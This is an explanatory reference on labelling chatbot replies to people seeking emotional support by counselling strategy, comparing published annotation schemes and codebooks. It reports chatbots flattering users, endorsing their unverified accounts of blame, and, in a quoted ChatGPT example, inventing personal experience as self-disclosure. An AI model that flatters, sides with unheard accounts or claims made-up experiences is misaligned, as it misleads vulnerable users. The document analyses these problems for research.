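# Labelling chatbot replies by counselling support strategy: reflection, validation, reframing and suggestion

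## What support strategies are and why chatbot replies are labelled with them

A support strategy is a way of helping someone in conversation, such as putting their feelings into words or suggesting a step they could take. Counsellors learn these strategies by name in training, and chatbot researchers use the same names to describe what a chatbot does when someone brings it a problem.

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "They gave the promotion to someone who started a year after me. My manager has never liked me. I feel sick about going in tomorrow." The chatbot answers: "It sounds as if you're dreading having to face everyone. Most people would be shaken by this after waiting so long. The panel may have been filling a gap in the team rather than ranking the two of you. You could ask your manager for half an hour this week to find out what decided it."

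The sentence about dreading having to face everyone is a reflection, which means putting the user's feeling or underlying meaning into words. The user never mentioned colleagues, so the chatbot inferred that part and could be wrong. "Most people would be shaken by this" is a validation, which means telling the user that the feeling is understandable. The remark about the panel is a reframing, another way to interpret the situation, and the half-hour with the manager is a suggestion, something the user could do. The chatbot never agrees that the manager dislikes the user. Agreeing with the user's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame is endorsement, which is easy to mistake for validation.

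### How many people ask chatbots for support

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. In the same survey, the share fell with age, from 20% among adults under 30 to 13% from 30 to 49, 4% from 50 to 64 and 2% from 65 up (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

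Other surveys give higher figures, mostly because they cover more kinds of use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of internet-using US adults in a May 2026 Elon University poll used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Half of that group agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings". That is 13–14% of everyone polled, which is close to Pew's result.

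Estimates vary even more among young people. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. 19.2% said yes, or about 8.2 million people nationally. A similar survey by the same team early that year had found 13.1%. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found only 2.7% among 24,132 students in England between February and May 2025.

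Okechukwu and colleagues think the way they framed their question may have lowered the figure. They asked students which sources of mental health support they had used in the past year, and AI was one option on a list that ran from websites to specialist services. Many other researchers start from AI use and ask what people do with it. A fourteen-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day may not think of that as using mental health support. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, note that published estimates may differ because they count different things. Of the figures here, Pew's comes from the question closest to the exchange above.

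### Where the names come from

The psychologist Carl Rogers argued in the 1940s that a helper should mirror back what clients say, because hearing their own words helps people explore their problems further. Hill, Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills*, trace later training programmes back to this idea. Around 1970, Robert Carkhuff and Allen Ivey each built a programme that taught specific skills, including restatement and reflection of feeling, in a structured group format.

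Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, based her model of helping mainly on Carkhuff's. Hill's *Helping skills* (2020), the fifth edition of her textbook, presents it to undergraduates and first-year graduate students. *Formality in psychotherapy* describes a university clinic in Hong Kong whose trainee counsellors learned their skills from the model. The model divides helping into three stages, and Hill and colleagues give the goals and skills of each as follows.

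| Stage | What the helper is trying to do | Skills taught |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Build the relationship, help clients tell their stories, explore thoughts and feelings | Open questions, restatements, reflections of feelings, disclosures of feelings |
| Insight | Make clients more aware, help them understand themselves and the relationship with the helper | Challenges, open questions, interpretations, disclosures of insight, immediacy |
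| Action | Help clients change something: relax, alter a behaviour, rehearse one, or make a decision | Open questions, information, direct guidance, disclosures of strategies |

Disclosure means telling the client something from the helper's own experience. A challenge addresses a discrepancy in the client's views or encourages the client to think or feel in a new way. An interpretation proposes a deeper pattern or motive behind what the client has described. Immediacy means talking about the relationship between helper and client.

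Reflection appears in the exploration stage under nearly the same name, and suggestion corresponds roughly to direct guidance in the action stage. Reframing has no entry of its own, though challenges and interpretations come close, since Hill and colleagues describe the insight skills as giving the client "a new and different perspective". Validation is not on the list. Both reframing and validation do appear in research on how people regulate their own and one another's emotions, which Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) drew on for their study of chatbot replies, *What Users Cannot See*. They define emotional validation as naming the user's feelings as understandable, and cognitive reappraisal, which this reference calls reframing, as offering an alternative interpretation. A researcher who wants all four strategies on one list therefore has to combine traditions and decide how to handle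 the overlaps.

Hill's students learn the exploration skills first because the insight skills build on them. The chatbot in the example went from exploration to action in four sentences, after a single message. This is not an error in itself, because Hill does not treat the stages as a rigid sequence, but a counsellor would normally want to know more about the manager before offering another view of the panel's decision.

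### Schemes, codebooks and annotators

To turn names like these into data, researchers use a labelling scheme, a fixed list of strategies with definitions. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted Hill's model into a scheme of eight strategies for ESConv, their dataset of 1,053 English support conversations. An annotator then labels the conversations turn by turn, a turn being everything one speaker says before the other speaks again. Two annotators given only the strategy names would soon label similar turns differently, so they work from a codebook, which contains the written definitions, examples, and rules for choosing between labels when two seem to fit.

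The wording of a codebook can lead two annotators to label the same reply differently, even if neither has misread it. Liu and colleagues define providing suggestions as suggesting how to change, and they warn annotators to "be careful to not overstep and tell them what to do". If a chatbot wrote, "Ring your manager tomorrow and demand an explanation," one annotator might label this a suggestion, although a heavy-handed one. Another might withhold the label because the reply tells the user what to do.

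The warning about manner makes sense for the supporters in ESConv, because they chose a strategy before writing each message and could still act on the warning. For an annotator who reads the message afterwards, it confuses the type of strategy with how skilfully the supporter used it. A codebook for annotators would do better to define a suggestion as anything the reply proposes the user could do, however bluntly, and to treat bluntness as a separate judgement.

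### Three separate questions

A strategy label describes only which strategy a reply uses, not how well the reply uses it or whether it helps the user. People often confuse these three things, partly because "validating" and "reflective" are compliments in ordinary speech.

An annotator can usually tell which strategy a reply uses by reading it and the message before it with the codebook to hand. Judging the reply's quality takes more knowledge of the user and the situation. If the user in the example had written that missing the promotion was a relief, "It sounds as if you're dreading having to face everyone" would be a bad reflection, but it would still be a reflection because it tries to put a feeling into words. Counselling teachers rely on the same distinction. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* describes a course in which psychology students watch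 a video of each skill used poorly and then one of it used well, and both videos would get the same label.

Hill and colleagues remark that trainees can produce a grammatically correct approximation of a reflection after a short training session, but that applying the skill with a client is much harder. Language models produce correct grammatical form more reliably than anything else, so a reflection in a chatbot's reply is weak evidence that anyone would feel understood by it.

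To find out whether a reply helps, researchers have to measure something about the user. Liu and colleagues asked people seeking support to rate the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. In one example, a student whose school had closed without warning went from 5 to 2. During the chat, users also gave the supporter's messages up to five stars for helpfulness. The resulting dataset, ESConv, therefore has separate records of each message's strategy, the user's helpfulness ratings and the change in distress. Average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14, but this cannot show that the strategies caused the improvement, because a fall in intensity was one of the criteria for including a conversation and there was no comparison group who went without support.

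A user's opinion is not a safe substitute for measuring change. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful. They caution that this figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, and may be a poor measure of the advice's quality.

Research on human helpers has the same gap. In 2002, Hill and a colleague developed separate questionnaires for the skills a client noticed, the quality of the relationship and the quality of the session. But Hill and colleagues say one flaw of the early studies of skills training was that researchers had seldom investigated whether clients had better results when helpers used the skills.

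### Why label replies as well as asking which one people prefer

Researchers routinely compare two chatbots by letting people try both and say which they like better. These preferences matter, if only because people get no support from a chatbot they have stopped using, but they don't show what the preferred chatbot did differently. Liu and colleagues had people chat with two versions of a chatbot, both trained on ESConv, one of which picked a strategy before writing each message. That version won 51 of 100 comparisons and lost 34, with the rest tied, a margin just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also judged it more skilful at comforting them, by 54 to 34. A developer could not tell from these tallies alone whether it comforted people better because it offered more validation, made fewer premature suggestions or just had a warmer tone.

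Labels provide that description, and they sometimes show differences that don't appear in people's ratings. The raters Chi and colleagues recruited found replies about equally helpful even when the replies differed in how much they reframed or endorsed the user's view.

Labels also let researchers count how often each strategy is used. Of the 14,855 messages that supporters wrote in ESConv, 20.9% were questions, 15.6% were suggestions and 7.8% were reflections of feelings. Language models make such counts practical on a much larger scale. Chi and colleagues had two language models check 8,930 chatbot replies for nine behaviours each, which took about 80,000 yes-or-no decisions per model. Two trained human annotators checked the models on 60 replies.

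Finally, a label describes the words of a reply, whoever wrote them, so it can be used to compare people with chatbots. Counselling researchers were already using counts to compare the same people at two points in time. In a 2008 study, Hill and others recorded what undergraduates did in short helping sessions before and after training in exploration skills. After training, the students used more of those skills and talked for less of the session. The same method can compare people with chatbots, provided that the annotators apply one scheme in the same way to both. Preferences are harder to compare across studies, because a person who picks the better of two replies has judged it only against the other one.

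## Choosing a set of strategies

The same chatbot reply can get quite different labels under different published schemes. In the promotion example, the chatbot remarked that the panel may have been filling a gap in the team. One scheme has two categories that fit this remark, and several others have none. Most of these differences arise because the schemes were designed for different kinds of conversation, ranging from crowdworkers comforting strangers to therapists helping people quit smoking.

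### ESConv's eight strategies

Liu and colleagues took seven strategies from Hill's helping skills: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, and information. They added an eighth category, "others", for pleasantries and anything else that did not fit.

Liu and colleagues wanted to cover the support that friends, relatives and peers give each other, rather than professional counselling, so they replaced Hill's insight stage with one called comforting, in which the supporter shows empathy and understanding. Insight usually involves re-interpreting what someone does and feels, which they considered difficult and risky for supporters without much experience. They also left out challenging, because they thought pointing out someone's irrational beliefs takes professional experience that the average person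 lacks.

ESConv therefore has no category for reframing. Leaving it out was a sensible precaution for the crowdworkers who wrote the messages, but it makes less sense in a scheme for describing chatbots, which offer people new interpretations of their problems whether or not anyone has judged them competent to do so. If reframing is risky when inexperienced people do it, researchers have more reason to count it. An annotator using ESConv's list would have to label the remark about the panel as information, which includes opinions, or as others.

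ESConv has no category for validation either. In the conversation with the student whose school had closed, the supporter wrote, "I can see how that would make you frustrated," which is labelled restatement or paraphrasing. An earlier message, "That is really upsetting and stressful," is labelled affirmation and reassurance, together with a sentence of praise. Affirmation and reassurance makes up 16.1% of the supporters' messages, but that figure doesn't separate messages that told people their feelings were understandable from those that praised them or promised that things would improve.

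Later researchers reuse the names of the eight strategies but sometimes change the definitions. Liu and colleagues define affirmation as affirming the help-seeker's strengths, motivation and capabilities. *EmoDynamiX* (2024), which presents a model for predicting the supporter's next strategy, adds the help-seeker's "ideas" to that definition and drops the warning against telling people what to do from the definition of suggestions. The labels in the dataset are still the original ones. But someone who labels new replies using the later definitions could reasonably count "You're right, your manager has never liked you" as an affirmation because it affirms an idea, though the original definition gives no grounds for this.

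### Longer lists: ExTES and ESCoT

Other researchers thought eight strategies were too few. In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) compiled 16 for their dataset, ExTES, drawing on Hill's work and on guidance that the World Health Organization issued at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. ChatGPT wrote the dataset's 11,177 support conversations, starting from 87 examples that the researchers had prepared by hand.

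ExTES has categories for validation and reframing, which ESConv lacks. Emotional validation is the most common label, at 19.8%. Reframing is split into two categories, "provide different perspectives" (3.4%) and "reframe negative thoughts" (2.1%). The other thirteen categories are reflective statements, clarification, empathetic statements, affirmation, offering hope, avoiding judgement and criticism, suggesting options, collaborative planning, sharing information, normalising experiences, promoting self-care, stress management, and others.

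Several of these strategies overlap. The example reply for emotional validation describes a user's frustration as "completely understandable", and the one for normalising experiences describes a user's guilt about self-care as common. It would be hard to explain to an annotator why these need separate labels. The definition of suggesting options includes offering "alternative perspectives", which the two reframing categories also cover. Avoiding judgement is more a way of using the other strategies than a strategy itself, and an annotator can't point to the sentence in which a reply does it.

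Dividing a strategy into several categories also makes it look less common. ExTES spreads suggestions over four categories: suggesting options (6.2% of labels), collaborative planning (3.6%), promoting self-care (2.7%) and stress management (2.5%). Most of what falls under the last three would count as a suggestion in ESConv, where providing suggestions accounts for 15.6% of labels. The four ExTES categories add up to 15.0%, but comparing only suggesting options with the ESConv figure makes ChatGPT appear to have made far fewer suggestions than the human supporters did.

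Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ESCoT*, took a more conservative approach. They kept ESConv's eight categories and, with advice from experienced counsellors, added six more of Hill's skills:

- summarise: recap the main themes of the conversation so far
- imagery: ask the user to picture a situation or outcome
- specify: ask for a concrete instance of something the user said in general terms
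- take responsibility: encourage users to take suitable responsibility for their actions
- homework assignment: give the user a task for practising what came up in the conversation
- immediacy: share the supporter's feelings about the user or their relationship

Zhang and colleagues accepted a category only if it was distinct from the existing ones, understandable even without a description, and identifiable from a few sentences. These are good tests for any addition to a scheme, and "avoid judgement and criticism" would fail the third. None of their six new categories is validation or reframing, so switching from ESConv's list to theirs would not help a researcher interested in those two. In one ESCoT conversation, the supporter's "I can understand why you're feeling that way" is labelled affirmation and reassurance, as it might have been in ESConv.

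Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extended list was an improvement. They had ChatGPT write conversations about 60 situations from ESConv, using one prompt that named no strategies, one with ESConv's list and one with the extended list. Fifteen people with counselling backgrounds then ranked these conversations along with the original human ones. For helpfulness, the conversations written with the extended list won 340 of their 540 comparisons. Those written with ESConv's list won 286, about the same as the 284 for those written with no strategies named, and the human conversations won 153. The raters agreed only modestly with one another, but the extended list also came first on the other five qualities they considered, including safety and coherence.

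This is evidence that the longer list works better as instructions for a language model, but not that annotators can apply 14 categories consistently to conversations somebody else wrote. Annotators have to recognise a strategy such as imagery from the text, without knowing what the writer intended.

In *CounselPlex*, Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026) converted 3,009 conversations from ESConv and ESCoT into synthetic speech and trained a spoken counselling model on part of them. The human supporters in ESConv and ChatGPT in ESCoT worked from strategy lists that did not include reframing, so its absence may affect how newer models talk as well as how researchers label their replies.

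### Codes from motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who have mixed feelings about changing a habit. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. In 2003, William Miller, who helped develop the style, worked with Theresa Moyers and others to write the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a manual for labelling these conversations. Moyers and other colleagues also produced the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which measures how closely a counsellor follows the style and includes quality ratings. Trained annotators use such manuals to label what the counsellor does, such as reflecting, and what the client does, such as arguing for change.

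Recordings of real counselling are mostly private, so Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, in *Anno-MI*, built the AnnoMI dataset from demonstrations on YouTube and Vimeo. They obtained permission to use 133 conversations, 110 showing good motivational interviewing and 23 showing bad. Ten experienced practitioners labelled the transcripts using a simplified scheme based on the two manuals. The scheme classifies each counsellor utterance as mainly a question, a reflection, "input" or something else.

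The full version of AnnoMI divides the first three further (Wu, 2023, *Natural Language Processing for Motivational Interviewing Counselling*). Input can be information, advice, options or goal-setting. A closed question asks for a yes or no, a number or a specific fact, and an open question leaves the client free to answer in many ways. A simple reflection shows that the counsellor has understood the client but adds little, and a complex reflection interprets or explores what the client said.

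Wu describes a client whose mother insists on her independence, calls four times a day with trivial questions and then gets angry at the advice. "Things are very stressful with your mother" is a simple reflection. A complex reflection would be that the client has a hard time working out what the mother really wants, because the client never said so. In the promotion example, "You feel sick about going in tomorrow" would have been a simple reflection. "It sounds as if you're dreading having to face everyone" is complex because the chatbot added the idea of facing colleagues.

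This distinction is useful for chatbots because a complex reflection is a guess about someone's inner life and can be wrong, whereas a simple one usually risks only sounding like an echo. ESConv instead separates restating content from describing feelings, so both "You feel sick about going in tomorrow" and the guess about colleagues would be reflections of feelings there. AnnoMI includes restatements in its simple reflections.

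AnnoMI has no separate label for validation or reframing. The two manuals behind it may have such labels, since the AnnoMI team did not set out to apply either manual in full. The team also began with a more ambitious scheme of its own and dropped several fields on which the practitioners hardly agreed, according to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023).

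### Schemes from empathy research

Researchers who study empathy in everyday conversation have made their own lists without starting from a theory of counselling. In *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, Welivita and Pu (2020) studied how people respond with empathy in EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of nearly 25,000 short exchanges in which one crowdworker described an emotional situation, happy or unhappy, and another responded. An expert labelled 521 of the listeners' sentences, and Welivita and Pu grouped the labels into 15 "response intents".

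The most common labels were questioning (24.4%), acknowledging (22.5%), agreeing (9.6%) and consoling (7.9%). The others were encouraging, sympathising, wishing, suggesting, sharing one's own thoughts, sharing one's own experience, advising, expressing care, expressing relief, disapproving and appreciating. There is no label for reflection, validation or reframing. A sentence such as "That sounds like double good news" counts as acknowledging, and an annotator would probably label most reflections of distress as acknowledging too.

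The list has a category for agreeing, but it covers more than endorsement. To collect more examples for training a classifier, Welivita and Pu searched the dataset for phrases typical of each intent, and their phrases for agreeing included "i completely understand". The difference between understanding a feeling and sharing an opinion matters little when someone is talking about a holiday, but a great deal when they believe that their manager is persecuting them.

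Other empathy schemes grade replies instead of labelling the strategies used in them. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Epitome, in which annotators read replies from mental health forums and mark aspects of empathy as strong, weak or absent. These grades measure how much empathy a reply expresses, so a researcher who wants to know whether it reflected a feeling or offered advice needs a different scheme.

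### Schemes made for chatbots

Lists of counselling strategies mostly name what a helper should do. They rarely include agreeing with a client's unfounded belief, because supervisors train counsellors not to do it. An annotator using ESConv's list would probably label "Your manager clearly has it in for you" as "affirmation" or "others", which would make it look harmless.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, made a scheme for companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that does include it. They started with a draft based on earlier work, including Welivita and Pu's intents and ESConv. Two of them then coded 1,000 turns from chatbot conversations in ten rounds of 100. After each round, the team compared codes and merged or split categories. They ended with seven categories for the chatbot's turns: emotional validation, belief agreement, relational caring,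 functional support, follow-up questions, "boundary, pushback, or referral", and other.

Belief agreement corresponds closely to endorsement, and listing it alongside emotional validation makes annotators decide whether a reply accepts a feeling or a claim. Referral means sending the user to someone else for help. It matters more for a chatbot than for a counsellor, because people are often referred to counsellors in the first place. Chu and colleagues also label each user turn, for example as distress, a request for help or the expression of a significant belief, so a researcher can see what the chatbot was agreeing with.

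However, this scheme has no category for reflection or reframing. The table compares the six schemes on the four strategies from the promotion example.

| Scheme | Origin | Number of categories | Reflection | Validation | Reframing | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Hill's helping skills, adapted for supporters who are not professional counsellors | 8 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ESCoT | ESConv plus six more of Hill's skills | 14 | Yes | No | No | Yes, with homework separate |
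| ExTES | Hill's skills and World Health Organization guidance | 16 | Combined with paraphrase | Yes, with normalising separate | Yes, two categories | Yes, several categories |
| AnnoMI | MISC and MITI | 4, or 9 with subtypes | Yes, simple and complex | No | No | As subtypes of input |
| Response intents | Everyday empathetic conversations | 15 | No | No | No | Yes, suggesting and advising |
| Companion chatbot scheme | Earlier schemes and real chatbot conversations | 7 | No | Yes | No | Part of functional support |

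Only ExTES covers all four strategies, but its categories overlap more than those of the other schemes. A researcher who wants to study these strategies will probably have to adapt one of the lists. The number of categories is a poor guide to which list to start from. ESCoT has twice as many as the companion chatbot scheme but still has no label for validation.

### Few categories or many

Using more categories can describe a reply more precisely, but annotators disagree more often about how to apply them. AnnoMI shows how large this effect can be. All ten practitioners labelled the same seven transcripts, and Wu calculated their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

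Kappa between the practitioners was 0.66 for whether an utterance contained a reflection at all. It fell to 0.50 when Wu also required them to agree on whether the reflection was simple or complex. Much of the remaining agreement came from utterances that obviously contained no reflection. Among utterances where at least one practitioner saw a reflection, kappa was only 0.32. The practitioners were experienced specialists using a distinction from their own field, so a team of students is unlikely to do better without a very good codebook.

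Annotators agreed more on questions, with 0.87 for whether there was a question and 0.74 for whether it was open or closed. How much a finer distinction lowers agreement therefore depends on what annotators have to judge. They can usually tell from a question's wording whether it invites a yes or no, but to tell a simple reflection from a complex one, they have to decide how much the counsellor added to what the client meant.

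Rare categories are another problem, because a classifier cannot learn much from a handful of examples. Welivita and Pu's expert labelled only five sentences (0.95% of the total) as "appreciating" and six as "disapproving". For automatic labelling, Welivita and Pu kept the eight most common intents and grouped everything else as "neutral", reasoning that the remaining intents carried less emotion. About one sentence in six went into this category.

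That simplification has odd results for research on support, because it keeps the label for suggesting but drops the one for advising. "Maybe you two should go to the pet store", an example of suggesting, keeps its label, while "Don't take too much money with you", an example of advising, becomes neutral. If a researcher applied the shortened list to a chatbot's replies, the count of suggestions could fall just because the chatbot phrased them more forcefully.

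The companion chatbot scheme has a similar problem with its label "boundary, pushback, or referral". A chatbot that points out how little evidence there is of the manager's dislike gets the same label as one that declines to discuss work or one that gives a helpline number. Grouping these replies makes sense for Chu and colleagues, who wanted to study responses that resist the user in some way. A study of reframing would most need to separate the first reply from the other two, which this label doesn't allow.

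Collecting detailed labels and merging them later avoids part of this dilemma. Wu calculated all three figures for reflection from the same set of labels, so a user of AnnoMI can separate simple and complex reflections or combine them. Wu and colleagues left these subtypes out of their first release after a preliminary study showed low agreement, but included them in the full release. Recovering validations from ESConv's affirmations, however, would require reading the messages again.

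Merging only works if each detailed category fits entirely inside a broader one. ExTES's "suggest options" doesn't, because it includes alternative perspectives. Adding it to the suggestions means counting some reframings as suggestions, but leaving it out loses most of the ordinary advice. The 15.0% calculated above therefore probably includes a few reframings.

Some evidence from machine learning also favours specific labels. Lahnala and colleagues took 18 labelling tasks related to empathy and, for every pair, trained a small language model on one task and then the other to check whether the first round of training helped with the second. Tasks with labels for specific components of empathy helped more often, and did harm less often, than tasks with a single broad rating or verdict. How finely a task's creators had defined empathy, and how directly their labels matched that definition,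 predicted the benefit better than dataset size did.

Two of the tasks used the same replies from mental health forums on Reddit. The one in the specific group used labels based on MITI for particular counselling behaviours. The one in the broad group used a yes-or-no label for whether the reply was consistent with motivational interviewing. The results support using specific labels, although the study measured what a model could learn from the labels, not how well people agreed on them. They also support defining categories precisely, which doesn't require having many of them. A researcher studying whether a chatbot reframes too early needs a well-defined category for reframing but doesn't need to distinguish open from closed questions.

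### What counselling schemes assume about the speaker

Hill's skills are meant for human helpers. In one ESCoT conversation, ChatGPT, playing a therapist, writes "I've struggled with procrastination and self-doubt as well", which is labelled self-disclosure. A human therapist could say this truthfully and usefully, but a chatbot that says it to a real user has made the experience up. The label would still record it as an ordinary support strategy. Immediacy has the same problem, because it involves sharing the helper's feelings about the client. A scheme for chatbots should either include a separate category for invented experiences and feelings or have annotators flag them.

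Some skills also assume that the relationship will continue. A counsellor who sets homework can ask about it at the next session and help if it went badly, but a chatbot may set the same homework for someone who never returns to the conversation. Researchers can still use homework as a category, but they shouldn't take the label as a sign that the user is getting anything like a course of counselling.

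Motivational interviewing rests on the stronger assumption that the client would benefit from a change and that the counsellor knows which one. Of the 133 conversations in AnnoMI, 28 are about drinking less and 21 about stopping smoking. The practitioners labelled each client utterance as change talk (favouring the change), sustain talk (resisting it) or neutral. These labels make sense when the aim is to stop smoking. In the promotion example, however, the user could confront the manager, look for another job or let the matter go, and an annotator has no basis for calling one of these the change and the others resistance.

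The same assumption affects how researchers should read the figures for advice. In AnnoMI's demonstrations of good counselling, 28% of the counsellors' utterances were mainly reflections and 11% were mainly input. In the bad demonstrations, 7% were reflections and 33% were input. Some of this gap was to be expected, because the bad demonstrations were meant to show what not to do, and frequent instructions and suggestions are part of what practitioners mean by bad motivational interviewing. The percentages therefore don't by themselves justify marking a chatbot down when it advises more than it reflects.

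Even if the gap were just as large in real sessions, it would be evidence only about people who are ambivalent. Counsellors hold back advice from smokers because most smokers have heard it already and need to find their own reasons to stop. A user who asks a chatbot how to word an email to their manager has decided what to do and wants help doing it. A reply with only reflections would closely match the good demonstrations but wouldn't help the user write the email.

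## Telling similar strategies apart

Once researchers have chosen a list of strategies, they have to decide how to distinguish them. A user might find "Anyone would be hurt by that" and "He was wrong to do that" equally comforting, but in the second the chatbot takes a side. If the codebook doesn't separate the two, researchers will count both as validation.

Suppose a user writes: "My brother told the whole family I'd lost my job before I was ready to. He did it to humiliate me. I've sent off forty applications since then and heard nothing." A reply to this message could raise almost every problem annotators have in telling the strategies apart.

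### Reflection and paraphrase

Here are two possible replies to the first sentence:

- "So your brother told everyone before you were ready."
- "So it hurt that your brother told everyone before you were ready."

The first is a paraphrase because it only restates what happened. The second is a reflection because it puts the user's feeling into words.

Inaba (2026), in *Beyond Reflection*, makes the same distinction. The study uses 11 labels for text-based, role-played counselling sessions in Japanese. Restating facts or events counts as paraphrase, and putting the client's emotions or personal meaning into words counts as reflection. Inaba treats the two as equivalent to simple and complex reflection in AnnoMI, but they don't quite match. If the user had written "I was hurt" and the chatbot answered "You were hurt", Inaba would count the reply as a reflection because it names a feeling, while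 in AnnoMI it would be a simple reflection because it adds nothing.

Other researchers use the same words for different things. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, label ten "tactics" in replies that people and language models wrote to Reddit users seeking support. Their paraphrasing category includes interpretations as well as restatements, and one example is "You must be terrified".

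Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, do nearly the opposite. They define "reflective statements" as restatements that add no interpretation, and classify guesses about what an experience feels like as "empathetic statements". Their reflective statements are therefore mostly what Inaba calls paraphrases.

A workable rule is to label a sentence as a reflection if it names a feeling or states what the event means to the user, even if it repeats the user's own words. Any other restatement is a paraphrase. To measure how often a chatbot guesses at feelings, annotators can separately mark whether the user had already expressed the feeling.

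Annotators can mistake a paraphrase for a reflection when it contains the word "feel". "You feel that he did it to humiliate you" reports an opinion that the user stated outright. Annotators can check by replacing "feel" with "think". If the meaning stays the same, the sentence is a paraphrase. "You feel humiliated" no longer makes sense with "think", so it is a reflection.

### Validation, affirmation, reassurance and endorsement

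Reflection, validation, reframing and suggestion are hard to tell apart because they all usually sound supportive. Asking what would make the sentence wrong helps to distinguish them.

| Reply | Strategy | What would show it to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone would be hurt by that." | Validation | Most people would not mind |
| "You kept going, and that took determination." | Affirmation | The user gave up after two applications |
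| "It will get better." | Reassurance | Things stay as they are or get worse |
| "He was wrong to do that." | Endorsement | The brother had a good reason, or it happened differently |

Affirmation concerns the user's strengths or efforts, and reassurance means telling the user that things are or will be all right. Whether to endorse a user's complaint about their brother, for example, depends on what the brother did and why, and the chatbot has heard only the user's version.

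#### What counts as endorsement

A reply endorses the user's account when it presents a claim about cause, motive or blame as true, and not just as something the user believes. It can do this without any words of agreement:

- "It makes sense to be hurt when you think he meant to humiliate you."
- "It makes sense to be hurt when he meant to humiliate you."

Both sentences validate the hurt. The second also assumes that the brother acted out of malice, so it needs both the validation and endorsement labels, or just endorsement if the scheme allows only one. Annotators who look for phrases such as "you're right" will miss the endorsement.

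Endorsement can be unflattering. If the user had written "It's my own fault for hiding it from them" and the chatbot had replied "Yes, you should have told them sooner", the chatbot would be endorsing the user's self-blame. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since someone who describes being hit by a partner may need to hear that the partner was wrong.

Chu and colleagues define belief agreement as endorsing "the substance of a user's belief or claim", which ought to cover "He was wrong to do that". But they told the language model that labelled the conversations to reserve this category for philosophical, religious or universal worldviews. If a user complained about a partner and the chatbot answered "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere", the correct label was emotional validation.

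The belief agreement category therefore leaves out most of the endorsement a support chatbot is likely to give. The model labelled 10.6% of the 22,878 chatbot turns as emotional validation and 1.9% as belief agreement, but emotional validation included siding with someone against a partner or brother. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the chatbots comforted people far more often than they sided with them.

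Gueorguieva and colleagues have no category for endorsement, and their examples suggest that annotators would divide it between validation and emotional expression, which covers the writer's own reactions and opinions. They count "I believe you" and "You're not overreacting" as validation, and "I can't believe he did that" as emotional expression. But "I believe you" is an endorsement if the user has just said that the brother acted out of spite. "You're not overreacting" is a borderline case. It is a validation if everyone accepts what happened and the only question is whether the hurt is reasonable, but it becomes an endorsement if the reaction is reasonable only if the user's version of events is true.

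#### Definitions that write the boundary in

Some newer definitions address this problem. Zou and colleagues define emotional validation as acknowledging that the user's feelings are understandable in context, "without endorsing inaccurate beliefs or judging the Seeker's choices". They wrote this for a language model that composes replies, and as a writing instruction it is clearly better than telling the model to be validating.

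It would work less well in a codebook, because annotators usually can't tell whether the belief is inaccurate. Nobody reading the conversation knows why the brother told the family. *RESCUE-BENCH* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principle that annotators should be able to tell labels apart using what they can observe in the conversation. Its annotators work with videos of couples and families in therapy, where the person being blamed is often in the room to give another version. Annotators of chatbot conversations rarely get that second version. For them, the definition could be "without taking a position on what caused the problem or who is to blame", which they can check against the words of the reply.

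Zou and colleagues also define affirmation as recognising a specific strength, effort or value "without exaggeration or empty praise". As with ESConv's warning about telling people what to do, an annotator who took this literally would withhold the label from replies that fall short of it. "You're amazing" would not be labelled as affirmation, so the count of affirmations would leave out the chatbot's flattery. Inaba also wants to distinguish specific praise from generic praise, because a chatbot that praises everything may just be flattering its users. It is safer to label both as affirmation and record separately whether the praise refers to anything the user did.

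#### Validation and its neighbours

Inaba's annotation instructions explicitly separate validation from affirmation. An affirmation must positively evaluate the client's strengths, efforts or actions, so empathising with an emotion or validating it is not enough. Praise for a third party doesn't count either, which rules out "Your sister sounds very kind". This boundary matters to Inaba's study, which compares how affirmation and reflection relate to session quality.

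Under the rule, validation counts as reflection rather than affirmation. For example, Inaba lists "It makes sense that you would feel that way" as a reflection, though most other schemes would label it validation. Inaba says the affirmation label has the same definition as ESConv's affirmation and reassurance, but ESConv's label covers "That is really upsetting and stressful", which Inaba's rule would exclude.

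Other definitions don't clearly separate affirmation from validation. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares how well people and language models write the next message in a support conversation, defines affirmation as positively reinforcing someone's "strengths, feelings, or actions". Because this definition includes feelings, any validation could also count as affirmation.

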